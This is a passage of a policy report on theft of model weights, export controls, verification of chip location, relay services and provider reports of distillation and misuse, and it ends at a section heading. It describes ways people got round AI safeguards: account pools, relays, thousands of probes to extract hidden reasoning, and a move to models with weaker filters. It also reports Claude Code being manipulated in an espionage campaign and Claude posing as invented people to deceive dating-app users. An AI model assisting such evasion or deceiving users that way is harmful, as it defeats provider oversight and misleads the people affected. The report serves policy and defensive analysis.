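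In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that on 20 August the judge overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence could not show beyond reasonable doubt that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The seven trade-secret convictions stood.

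The sentence was much lower than the maximum of ten years for each of those counts. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay more than $189,000. The judge went above the standard range of zero to six months because he thought that range did not reflect how serious the theft was. Ding is appealing his conviction.

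In October 2026, the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities connected with former Google engineer Ding, according to *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* (Hess, 2026). MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* describes the entities as his business network. Sanctions can make it harder for foreign companies to do business, but they cannot erase knowledge or files those companies may already have.

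The case is useful evidence of how an insider can work unnoticed for months, but it provides little evidence of how often people steal weights. Copying leaves the original file in place, so a developer that misses the copying may never find out, and one that discovers a theft may choose not to disclose it. The small number of public cases could therefore reflect good security or poor detection.

### After the copy crosses a border

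Prosecutors could bring Ding to trial because he was in the United States. Had he moved to China first, the lack of an extradition treaty between the two countries would have been an obstacle. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy of a model, just as it cannot recall a published one. A foreign court could order the holder to delete the file, but the authorities would still have to find every copy.

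Borders matter much less to technical measures before a theft than after one. A two-person approval rule or a cap on outgoing data works the same way wherever the attacker is. However, a developer that stores model weights in several countries has to secure each site and comply with local law.

The United States briefly had a rule written specifically for the transfer of closed weights. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added them to its export controls as part of the broader AI Diffusion Rule. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes the new classification, 4E091, which covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 39 times as many as the 1,000 rented chips in the earlier example could perform in 30 days. Exporting such weights to any country would have required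 a licence, with an exception for companies based in a few allied countries. BIS would normally have refused licences for companies based elsewhere.

The rule did not control open-weight models or closed models less powerful than the best open one, so its scope would have shrunk as open models improved. It did cover some weights produced outside the United States, if the data centre that made them used controlled US chips. Companies relying on the exception for allies would have had to store the weights in facilities that met basic security requirements, so the export rule would also have set a security standard for some of the places from which weights could be stolen.

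None of this took effect in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS formally withdrew the rule in November 2026 through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which notes that the AI Diffusion Rule "has never been enforced". The new rule took effect on 19 November and mainly concerns chips and remote computing. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that it removed both 4E091 and the provision on weights made abroad.

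The removal of 4E091 matters more for deliberate transfers than for theft. A company that wants to send a model to a foreign subsidiary or customer might apply for a licence, but a thief would not. If weights were stolen, 4E091 would mainly have given prosecutors another offence to charge, and only if they could reach the thief.

Other US law still applies to closed weights. Stealing them can be trade-secret theft, as stealing Google's documents was. The general export regulations also restrict dealings that involve companies on the Entity List, embargoed destinations or certain military purposes, even for items with no special classification, so a developer that knowingly sent its weights to a listed company could still need a licence.

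The government can also restrict particular models, though the reach of its powers is disputed. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* examines two powers that the Commerce Department invoked in June 2026. The first, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, under a separate regulation, allows BIS to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China or Russia.

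Much of the dispute is about whether answering a foreign customer through an API counts as an export, since BIS earlier advised that remote use of software does not. Sending someone the weights is easier to describe as an export, because the recipient gets the file. Even so, Reddie (2026) writes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that it is unsettled how US export powers apply to AI models in practice.

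Chip rules can also indirectly affect the movement of models. Holland & Knight reads the explanation accompanying the November 2026 rule as covering some data centres whose customers supply models to companies based in China. A chip exporter may need a licence to supply such a data centre if it has reason to know about the arrangement and the computing power involved is large enough. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work for models whose weights are already public, but only at the right chokepoints. The same holds for a stolen model whose holder still needs chips.

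## Tests of chip location, identity checks and relayed access

US export rules allow the most advanced chips into some countries and not others, but after a chip has shipped, the seller often has only the buyer's word for where it is. One proposed remedy is to measure the chip's location over the network.

### Distance from a signed reply

The measurement starts when a landmark, a server in a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns it, and the landmark records how long the exchange took. The signature shows which chip answered. Because the number is new each time, nobody could have recorded the reply in advance.

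Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. The signal has to travel both ways, so the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark is

100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

If the reply takes 8 milliseconds, the chip is at most 800 km away. A circle of that radius around a landmark in Singapore includes peninsular Malaysia and part of Indonesia but no part of China. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km away, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip may be much closer than 800 km, because computing the signature and detours in the network take up some of the 8 milliseconds. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap.

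The 100 km figure assumes that the signal travels through fibre. Radio signals travel through air about 50% faster, so a radio link could increase the 800 km to about 1,200 km.

The chip's owner can delay a reply but cannot make it travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark. A slow reply is very little evidence of where the chip is. An export rule based on this method would have to require owners to show that their chips are in a permitted place, and treat repeated slow replies as a reason to inspect.

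Some designs try to estimate the chip's actual distance, not only its maximum. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes converting the delay into a distance and combining the distances from several landmarks. This is more precise, but it depends on assumptions about how indirect the network route is, which an owner can exploit. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that owners could make a chip appear to be elsewhere by slowing its replies or using unusually fast connections. Anyone who takes over a landmark can falsify the times directly. Avellar and Grunewald suggest registering each chip at a specific site and placing many landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

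Timing is poor at distinguishing places that are close together on opposite sides of a border. Johor Bahru, the capital of the Malaysian state of Johor, lies across a narrow strait from Singapore, about 20 km from Singapore's centre. That distance adds only 0.2 milliseconds to a round trip. *Server Location Verification and Server Location Pinning* (2016) puts the extra delay from the parts of the network near the two ends of a connection at about 5 milliseconds, or 25 times as much. Even perfect timing from one landmark would not be enough, because Singapore is about 50 km from end to end, and a circle around the city centre that reaches the island's western tip also covers Johor Bahru.

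### Trials on rented machines

Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, tried the timing method on machines rented as ordinary customers. In one trial, they got usable times for 30 of 48 landmarks, and the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. This ruled out nine false locations, including New York and Sydney, but not Reykjavik, which is more than 3,000 km from Sofia, where the machine was supposed to be.

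The researchers got much better results when a worldwide network of small measuring devices timed connections to the machine. For a machine with a B200, a recent chip from the American company NVIDIA, 169 devices got a response. The researchers discarded one impossibly short time, which they attributed to a wrong entry for the device's own location. The other 168 measurements placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre. The nearest device measured 0.79 milliseconds, which means the machine was within 79 km of it. For a machine with an older V100 chip, which had no measuring device so close, the error was up to 270 km. The method rejected all 11 false locations in both trials.

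These results suggest that timing can confirm the broad region of a machine whose operator cooperates. They do not show how well it would work against an operator who tries to fake the machine's location, and 44 km is still too coarse to tell Singapore from Johor. The devices timed a connection to the machine's network port, and the chip did not sign the replies, so linking that connection to a particular chip took separate evidence.

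Avellar and Grunewald mention a successful basic prototype on NVIDIA's H100 chips. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and a network of landmarks $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. These costs are small for a large chip maker. The method only works on chips that are running and connected, so it would miss a chip that someone diverted from a ship or warehouse.

### Recognising the chip

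A signed reply identifies a chip only while the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, point out that an attacker with laboratory equipment and physical possession of a chip might extract the key. The attacker could then move the chip abroad and leave another device in the permitted place to sign replies with the stolen key.

They propose recognising each chip by tiny manufacturing differences instead. Their program makes parts of the chip race one another to update a shared counter. The order in which they succeed varies from chip to chip and forms a fingerprint. The result also depends on a starting number that the landmark chooses, so an old answer won't work for a new challenge.

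Tee and Happel tested the program on 24 rented NVIDIA H200 chips. They ran it ten times on each chip with each of two starting numbers, 480 runs in all, then used some of the runs to identify which chip had produced the others. They identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time from a single run, and 100 per cent of the time when they took the better match from two runs (95 per cent confidence interval 98.5 to 100). Alpay and Alpay also reported 100 per cent accuracy with a different fingerprint, but their test was easier because they compared only two chips, which were different products.

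The program takes about 2.9 seconds per run, so a 1 per cent variation would make the timing uncertain by 29 milliseconds. That is equivalent to 2,900 km, enough to hide a move from Singapore to Hong Kong. An attacker who made the program run slightly faster could hide extra distance in the same way. Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and hard to shorten, but they have not shown that their program meets this requirement, or that fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages, travels or changes temperature. A system for millions of chips would also need more runs from each, because close matches between different chips become more likely as the number of chips grows.

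Avellar and Grunewald discuss a simpler check that does not use the network. The export authority would pick chips at random by serial number and ask the owner to send them to a nearby US embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. If 5 per cent of a large fleet had gone missing, a request for 20 chips would have about a 64 per cent chance of including a missing one, and a request for 60 about a 95 per cent chance. Staff would have to look for altered serial numbers and replicas. The deadline would make it hard to bring a chip back from far away, but returning one from just over the border would be much easier.

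### NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA offers a location check as part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring its data-centre chips. As NVIDIA described it in May 2026, the operator installs a small open-source program on its servers. The program monitors power use, temperature, workload and faults, and sends the readings to an online service that displays the operator's chips by site. The service can also use measurements signed by the chip to check that it is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. This check works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200.

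The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* relays a Reuters report that NVIDIA's software can indicate which country a chip is in by measuring the delay to the company's own servers. Its accuracy is comparable to other internet-based methods. That might be enough to tell Malaysia from China, but nothing in the description suggests it could tell Johor from Singapore.

At first, customers could decline the software. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought this made it unlikely to do much against smuggling, and noted that it cannot switch a chip off. NVIDIA has since put more pressure on customers to install it. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reported in November 2026 that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official partners, who get preferred access to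 chips. But NVIDIA did not automatically receive location data from every customer that used the software.

On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require all neoclouds (cloud companies that specialise in computing power for AI) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will let them verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, according to Business Today's *Nvidia creates new security and compliance roles as it tightens checks*. NVIDIA will also visit customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be.

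NVIDIA says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips, which a single large training project could use. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) cautions that this number measures how widely customers have installed the tool, not how well it detects diversion. An operator planning to divert chips would have good reason not to enrol them. An auditor would learn more by comparing the chips that report their location with those NVIDIA sold to the operator, and asking about any that don't report.

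Even a perfectly verified location does not show who is using a chip. If a data centre in Kuala Lumpur rents a chip to a customer in Shanghai, the chip sends landmarks the same signed reply, just as quickly, as it would if the customer were next door. The data centre has to check its customers to find out who is renting the chip.

### Checking a person's identity

Online services often check identity by asking the customer to photograph a passport or identity card and then record a short video of their face. Software checks the document for signs of forgery, compares the face in the video with the photograph on the document, and tries to detect masks, replayed recordings and computer-generated faces.

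The check can wrongly reject an honest customer or accept an impostor. Suppose a million people apply for accounts, including 1,000 whom the provider wants to exclude, and the check wrongly rejects 1 per cent of honest applicants and accepts 2 per cent of impostors. If all 1,000 use forged or stolen documents, 20 get in and 980 are rejected. The provider also rejects 9,990 honest people, so only about 9 per cent of its rejections are correct. A stricter setting would let in fewer impostors but reject more honest customers.

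A genuine person can also pass the check on someone else's behalf. Suppose 500 of the prohibited applicants get a friend or a paid stranger to open the account. Each helper is present and has a real document that matches their face, so the check accepts them at the same rate as honest applicants, 99 per cent, and 495 of the 500 applicants get an account. Of the other 500, 10 get in with forged or stolen documents. That makes 505 of the 1,000 prohibited applicants who succeed instead of 20, although the error rates have not changed. Better face-matching software would not stop the helpers, because their faces do match their documents.

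A provider can make account lending harder by repeating the face check without warning, for example before a sensitive request. The lender then has to stay available, which makes the arrangement more expensive. Someone who lends out accounts for a living may still find it worthwhile.

A person who deals with a supplier on a company's behalf may also not be who they claim to be. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 chip-smuggling case in which prosecutors alleged that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend checking the people present at an inspection against names and credentials submitted beforehand.

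For chip sales, they propose that exporters also search company filings for links to restricted organisations. They rate the effectiveness of such checks as "medium", and note that exporters can use them to screen a buyer before the sale but not to monitor what happens afterwards. Accredited auditors could confirm that an exporter had followed the procedure, but an exporter who follows it properly can still accept a buyer who is secretly buying for someone else.

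### An audit of relay services

When requests come through a relay service, the provider may learn only who runs the relay, even if its identity check is correct. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied whether customers of these services get the model they pay for. Most of the team worked at CISPA, a German research centre for information security.

The researchers began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 AI conferences. Among these, 92 projects used language models through an API, and 21 of those used at least one relay service. The researchers then searched other public code for the same services and repeated the process until they found no new ones. They found 17 services in total, whose addresses appeared in the code for 187 academic papers. Individuals who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17.

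The researchers tested only three of the relay services in depth, between September and December 2025. They tried eight models on each and compared the answers with those from the official services. On a set of medical examination questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82 per cent through the official service but about 37 per cent through the relays.

The researchers also sent questions designed to reveal which model was answering, since models differ in how they respond. On all three services, the answers identified the model as Gemini-2.5-flash, so the drop does not prove that the relays had substituted another model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the relays may have used the real model but cut back its reasoning before answering to save money. The researchers could not confirm this from outside.

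In 11 of the 24 combinations, however, the answers pointed to a different model from the one on sale. The researchers checked their method on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three with substituted models. It wrongly flagged honest services 3 per cent of the time and missed substitutions 5 per cent of the time. With a 3 per cent false-alarm rate, 24 honest combinations would produce fewer than one false alarm on average, so chance is unlikely to explain 11.

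| Model on sale | Relay service | Model the answers pointed to | Accuracy compared with the official service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | All three | Gemini-2.5-flash | About 47 points lower on medical questions |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | A | Gemini-2.5-pro | 40 points lower on competition mathematics |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A | DeepSeek-Chat | 39 points lower on competition mathematics |
| GPT-5 | A and E | GLM-4-9B | 2 to 8 points lower on competition mathematics |

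The GPT-5 result is a reason to be cautious about the test's exact identifications. GLM-4-9B is a small open-weight model, so it would be surprising if it came so close to GPT-5 in competition mathematics. The relay may have used another model that the test mistook for GLM-4-9B, or switched between models. The test gives good reason to doubt that customers were getting an unaltered GPT-5, but much weaker evidence of which model or models they got instead.

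A purchase from a relay does not prove that someone in a blocked country has used the advertised model, because the audit found that some customers receive a weaker one. Others do receive the advertised model. Service E's answers for GPT-5-mini matched that model and were close to the official service's in accuracy. The audit covered only three services, chosen partly for their popularity, so its figures do not show how common substitution is across the resale market.

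The study also does not measure misuse. The researchers found the relays through academic code, so the users they could see were mostly other researchers, and the study does not treat using a relay as misconduct in itself. The researchers sent harmful test requests, with techniques meant to get past the models' safeguards, which show how the services responded but not what paying customers asked for. The relays were not consistently more permissive than the official services. In one test, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 for harmfulness on the official service and about 0.67 through the relays. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 on the official service and 0.04 through one relay.

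The audit also did not test how well providers detect relays. Four of the 17 services had closed by the time of writing, but the researchers do not establish why. The services may have lost their accounts, run out of money or moved to a new name.

### Finding accounts that belong together

To shut down a relay, a provider must work out which accounts belong to it. Signals such as the shared payment methods and coordinated timing that Anthropic reported can help, but the provider must decide how similar two accounts have to be before it links them. This is difficult because there are so many possible pairs. A service with one million accounts has about 500 billion pairs, so a test that wrongly linked one unrelated pair in a million would produce about 500,000 false links. At one in a billion, it would still produce about 500.

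The provider can reduce the problem by comparing only accounts that share something unusual, such as a payment card. A group of 100 accounts has only 4,950 pairs, so even a test that was wrong once in 10,000 comparisons would usually produce at most one false link. This approach will miss accounts that a careful operator has kept separate.

Similar behaviour can also have an innocent cause. Zhang and colleagues found that the three relays each gave the same answers as the official Gemini-2.5-flash on between 49.57 and 49.65 per cent of the medical questions. The relays may have shared a supplier or used the same settings, but the researchers say that performance alone cannot establish the cause. They also found that 11 of the 17 services used open-source relay software, mainly one program and its derivative. Two accounts that behave alike may therefore belong to one operator, or to two operators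 who installed the same program.

Even when a provider links accounts correctly, it may identify only the relay, because it still cannot tell the relay's customers apart. It can close all the linked accounts, but that cuts off honest users along with anyone using the relay for fraud.

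## What AI companies report about banned accounts

AI companies publish some of what they know about attempts to get around their access rules in threat reports, which describe banned accounts and the people the companies believe were behind them. Anthropic's reports on distillation include enough figures for some simple calculations.

### The accounts behind 16 million exchanges

Anthropic attributed most of the 16 million exchanges it reported in February 2026 to MiniMax. It counted over 13 million from MiniMax, over 3.4 million from Moonshot and over 150,000 from DeepSeek, less than 1 per cent of the total.

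Anthropic had different evidence for each company. It traced metadata (technical information that accompanies each request) to particular researchers at DeepSeek. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Anthropic compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. It caught that campaign while it was still running, and saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. In some cases, other companies had noticed the same activity on their own platforms.

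A link to a named employee is better evidence than a network address, because a relay service replaces the user's address with its own. But an employee might also use Claude privately, so the case for an organised campaign also depends on how many requests there were and how repetitive they were. Anthropic has not published the metadata, so outsiders cannot check the link to the employee.

The 16 million exchanges average about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. If each account cost $20, a hypothetical price, replacing accounts would add about 3 cents to each exchange. A program sending one request a minute would reach 670 in about 11 hours, while a person asking 20 questions a day would need more than a month. The average is therefore consistent with both Anthropic closing busy accounts within a day and the operators using each account lightly for weeks to avoid attention.

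The average also doesn't show how unevenly the exchanges were spread across accounts. It would be the same if 20,000 accounts had made 50 exchanges each and the other 4,000 had made 3,750 each. Anthropic would then have stopped most accounts early, but 15 million of the 16 million exchanges would still have gone through the rest. The accounts may also have lasted longer than the average implies, because they carried other traffic. One relay network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

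### Larger campaigns after February

In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven Chinese companies: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Xiaomi, SenseTime, MiniMax and Zhipu (known outside China as Z.ai). Alibaba's campaign was the largest Anthropic had measured. Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a June letter to US senators. ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Largest AI Distillation Attack to Date* (2026) reports that the letter cited nearly 29 million exchanges through about 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

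| Activity | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, February report | Not stated | Over 16 million | About 24,000 | 670 |
| Alibaba, June letter | 45 days | Nearly 29 million | About 25,000 | 1,160 |
| Alibaba at its peak | One day | Nearly 3 million | More than 3,500 | 860 |
| Moonshot, requests forwarded from its own customers | 10 days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 56 |
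| Zhipu, processing of Claude's reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 2,800 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 | 270 |

At Alibaba's peak, each account made more exchanges in a day than the February accounts had averaged in total. Moonshot's accounts each made five or six a day, about as many as an ordinary person might. Most of Moonshot's accounts appeared to be in Singapore or Japan. A limit on requests per account might have caught Alibaba, but it would have missed Moonshot unless it was so low that it also stopped honest customers.

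The September report attributes over 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July. If the count in the June letter was complete up to 5 June, at least 122 million of these came in the following eight weeks, at more than three times the earlier daily rate. Alibaba's use of Claude may have grown quickly around the time Anthropic was reporting it, the June count may have left out much of the earlier use, or Anthropic may have changed how it counted.

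Alibaba used two main pools of accounts in the campaign. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second and the campaign continued. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so knowing who controls an account is not enough to determine who sent each request.

Anthropic says that other companies got Claude's answers without opening accounts themselves: SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, and MiniMax set up a relay service through a shell company to collect such conversations. Banning either company's own accounts would not stop either method.

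The September report gives totals for five of the seven companies, which add up to about 190 million exchanges, or 12 times the February figure. This is weak evidence that distillation grew, because the periods differ and Anthropic's detection may have improved. But the total does show that the measures announced in February had not reduced distillation to a low level.

### The companies' replies and the value of the data

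According to TechInformed, none of the three companies accused in February had replied publicly when it published its article. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment after the September report. The companies' silence leaves Anthropic's account without a detailed rebuttal but does not confirm the accusations.

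Fortune (2026) questioned where the line runs between improper distillation and standard industry practice. Anthropic says distillation becomes illicit when it is covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale. This definition does not address how much distillation improved the rival models.

Anthropic claimed in February that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It has since said that distillation produced significant gains in its own research with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. So even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have been enough to help. But distillation that works in a provider's own experiment may add little to a model whose developer already has good data.

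The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much training data a company obtained. Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Zhipu over ten days in June, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected. Xiaomi used Claude partly to grade answers, and Alibaba also used it to help with research and software for model development. Moonshot also used Claude's answers to serve its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model, and saved at least some of those exchanges for training.

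To measure the benefit, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the Claude data and once with a substitute, and compare the results. The accused companies could do this, but outsiders would need the companies' data and a great deal of computing power.

Other organisations have made similar accusations. Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025 and that Google published a tracker of such activity in 2026. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) describes an alert issued on 8 September by the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. In it, the agencies said six named Chinese companies had systematically extracted capabilities from US models since 2024. Five of the six also appear in Anthropic's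 September report.

This makes it less likely that Anthropic invented or badly misunderstood the pattern. But the agencies may have relied partly on the providers' own data, since Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. Press reports add even less independent evidence. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Chinese AI Firms Used 16 Million Claude Queries to Copy* (2026) took its totals from Anthropic.

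### What the countermeasures changed

In February, Anthropic said it had built software to recognise distillation and groups of coordinated accounts. It had also tightened checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It now tries to trace suspicious accounts to an organisation and act against them together. This should make the accounts harder to replace, though they may keep working while investigators map the network. Anthropic's systems can also require proof of identity when they detect signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and Anthropic bans the account if the user doesn't provide it.

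Other measures make a model's answers less useful for training another model. Claude, for example, now summarises its reasoning instead of showing it in full. Moonshot and DeepSeek found ways to recover the full reasoning, and Anthropic has since added further restrictions.

A company that Anthropic does not name sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different technique to try to obtain the reasoning. The vast majority failed, but the company used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A high refusal rate gives little protection against this approach, because the company can reuse any technique that works. If 99.9 per cent of the 12,000 techniques had failed, 12 would still have worked.

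The clearest example of a safeguard changing a user's behaviour involves Zhipu. Before releasing GLM-5.3, it tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model. Fable's cyber safeguards made the results worse, and Zhipu eventually gave up. Its employees switched to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and, mainly, to another US company's leading model, expressly because they judged the safeguards there to be weaker. Nobody outside Zhipu can say how much the extracted answers contributed to GLM-5.3's hacking skills.

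### Spies, criminals and researchers

Hacking can do serious damage sooner than distillation, which needs many exchanges and so gives a provider time to notice it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and tried to break into roughly 30 organisations around the world. A few of these attempts succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

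Anthropic stopped GTG-1002 after the first break-ins but before the group had got into most of its targets. A ban does not affect a group's staff, its other tools or any data it has stolen. The ban also did not stop the group's method from spreading. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen attackers of every class it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, work in the same largely automated way. Freely available software now reproduces much of this method.

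Anthropic caught a Russian-speaking espionage group at a late stage too, and linked it to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group based in Russia. The group had targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and had taken email from at least eight. It had also stolen more than 300,000 identity records from a government authority in North Africa. In July 2026, Microsoft published a report on one of the group's methods, which used hotel wi-fi to reach guests' devices. The report supports Anthropic's description of the operation but not its account of what Claude did, which only Anthropic's records could show.

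Criminals connected with ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, got round identity checks by stealing the credentials that companies use to pay for AI services. To the provider, requests made with a stolen credential appear to come from a real customer who has passed every check. The criminals used one credential for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. That was far too long, because in one case they went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours.

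A dating fraud shows how little of an operation one provider may see. An app studio based in China reached Claude through relay services and had it play more than 4,700 invented people. Over two weeks in April 2026, at least 25,000 users talked to them, believing they were real. The studio used other companies' models for images and suggested replies. Within a conversation, the instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Claude followed them in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with the other companies.

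Banned operators seem to come back, though the evidence is often indirect. In one biology case, Anthropic found that an account was a relay serving more than a dozen unrelated customers. One of them used Claude to write a grant application on the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and finished in about an hour. The relay's operator logged in through the same intermediary servers as a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. This may have been the operator behind those accounts or a different one renting the same servers.

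In two other biology cases, researchers in state-supported programmes used Claude to study or redesign toxins. Anthropic's biological safety filter let most of the work through by design, because the same research could lead to medicines. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026 for breaking its location rules. Those rules gave the company a reason to act when the purpose of the work was unclear, but a user's location is only a rough guide to danger. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of states it regards as adversaries, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

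These cases are a poor guide to typical misuse because Anthropic chose them for being notable and new. Anthropic also did a broader study of 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The distillation network had more than 20,000 accounts, over 24 times as many. The total number of banned accounts mainly reflects whichever kind of abuse needs the most accounts, which may not be the most harmful kind.

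### Statements to investors

Anthropic also described its safeguards in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed on 26 October when it applied to sell shares to the public. Investors can sue over a misleading filing, so companies tend to list every risk they can think of, including unlikely ones.

NDTV Profit reports a warning that users may get around Anthropic's filters and monitoring, and that customer checks vary by the channel used to reach its models. The relay networks described in February spread their requests across Anthropic's own API and cloud companies' platforms, so a strict check on one channel would have left the other open.

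CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning in the filing that someone might use a false identity to get a job at Anthropic and reach its secrets. Anthropic's September threat report describes relay services that open thousands of customer accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen credentials. The report lists these methods together, so it is unclear how many accounts got past an identity check and how many never faced one.

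Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has a financial interest in the rules its reports might influence. *The China Clause* (Zhou, 2026) notes the filing's warning that future US rules could stop the company from serving customers linked to China or require new access controls. Anthropic has consistently supported restrictions on chip exports and presented the February campaigns as an argument for them.

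Anthropic admits that researchers connected with hostile states "routinely evade" its access controls, and that attempts to extract Claude's reasoning succeeded. These admissions are easier to believe because they go against the company's interest in looking secure. They are better evidence that the controls have gaps than the ban totals are that the controls work.

### Estimating what providers miss

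A provider can count only the abuse it finds. If it bans 10,000 accounts one month and 20,000 the next, abuse may have doubled, or detection may have improved while abuse stayed the same. Some business customers have agreements under which the provider does not store their requests, so it cannot search them later for abuse. Anthropic says people have exploited these arrangements.

Two separate methods of detection would allow a rough estimate of the missing accounts. Biologists use the same approach to count animals, by marking some and seeing how many turn up in a second catch. If one method finds A accounts, a second finds B, and C accounts appear in both lists, the estimated total is

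A × B / C

Suppose that software that detects distillation finds 8,000 accounts, a separate search of payment records finds 6,000, and 4,000 appear in both. The estimated total is 12,000, and the two methods together found 10,000, so they missed about 2,000. This estimate assumes that being caught by one method does not make an account more likely to be caught by the other. In practice, both will probably catch careless operators and miss careful ones, so the number missed would be higher.

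A provider could measure detection more directly by asking outside testers to open 200 accounts in ways its rules forbid, without telling the staff who look for abuse. If those staff closed 140 within a month, the detection rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 63 to 76 per cent. The test would also show how many requests each account made before staff closed it, or in total if they never did. The result would apply only to operators about as skilled as the testers.

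Providers need to count wrongful bans separately. Successful appeals reveal some of them, but many people will not appeal, particularly if they would have to send a passport to a foreign company. A provider could instead have independent reviewers examine a random sample of bans. If 5 per cent of the sample were mistakes, a provider that had banned 24,000 accounts would have wrongly banned about 1,200.

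The provider would also need to track what happens after a ban. It could publish how many banned operators it recognises again within a month and how long their new accounts last. It cannot tell from its records whether the others gave up, came back unrecognised, or moved to another company. Several providers would have to compare records to find some of those who moved, and they would still miss anyone running an open-weight model on a private machine.

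## Field research on resold access in blocked countries

Providers can no longer observe people they have banned, but researchers can ask buyers and sellers of resold access what happens after a ban. Most of this research concerns mainland China, where many people use US models even though OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer theirs.

### Listings, forums and conversations

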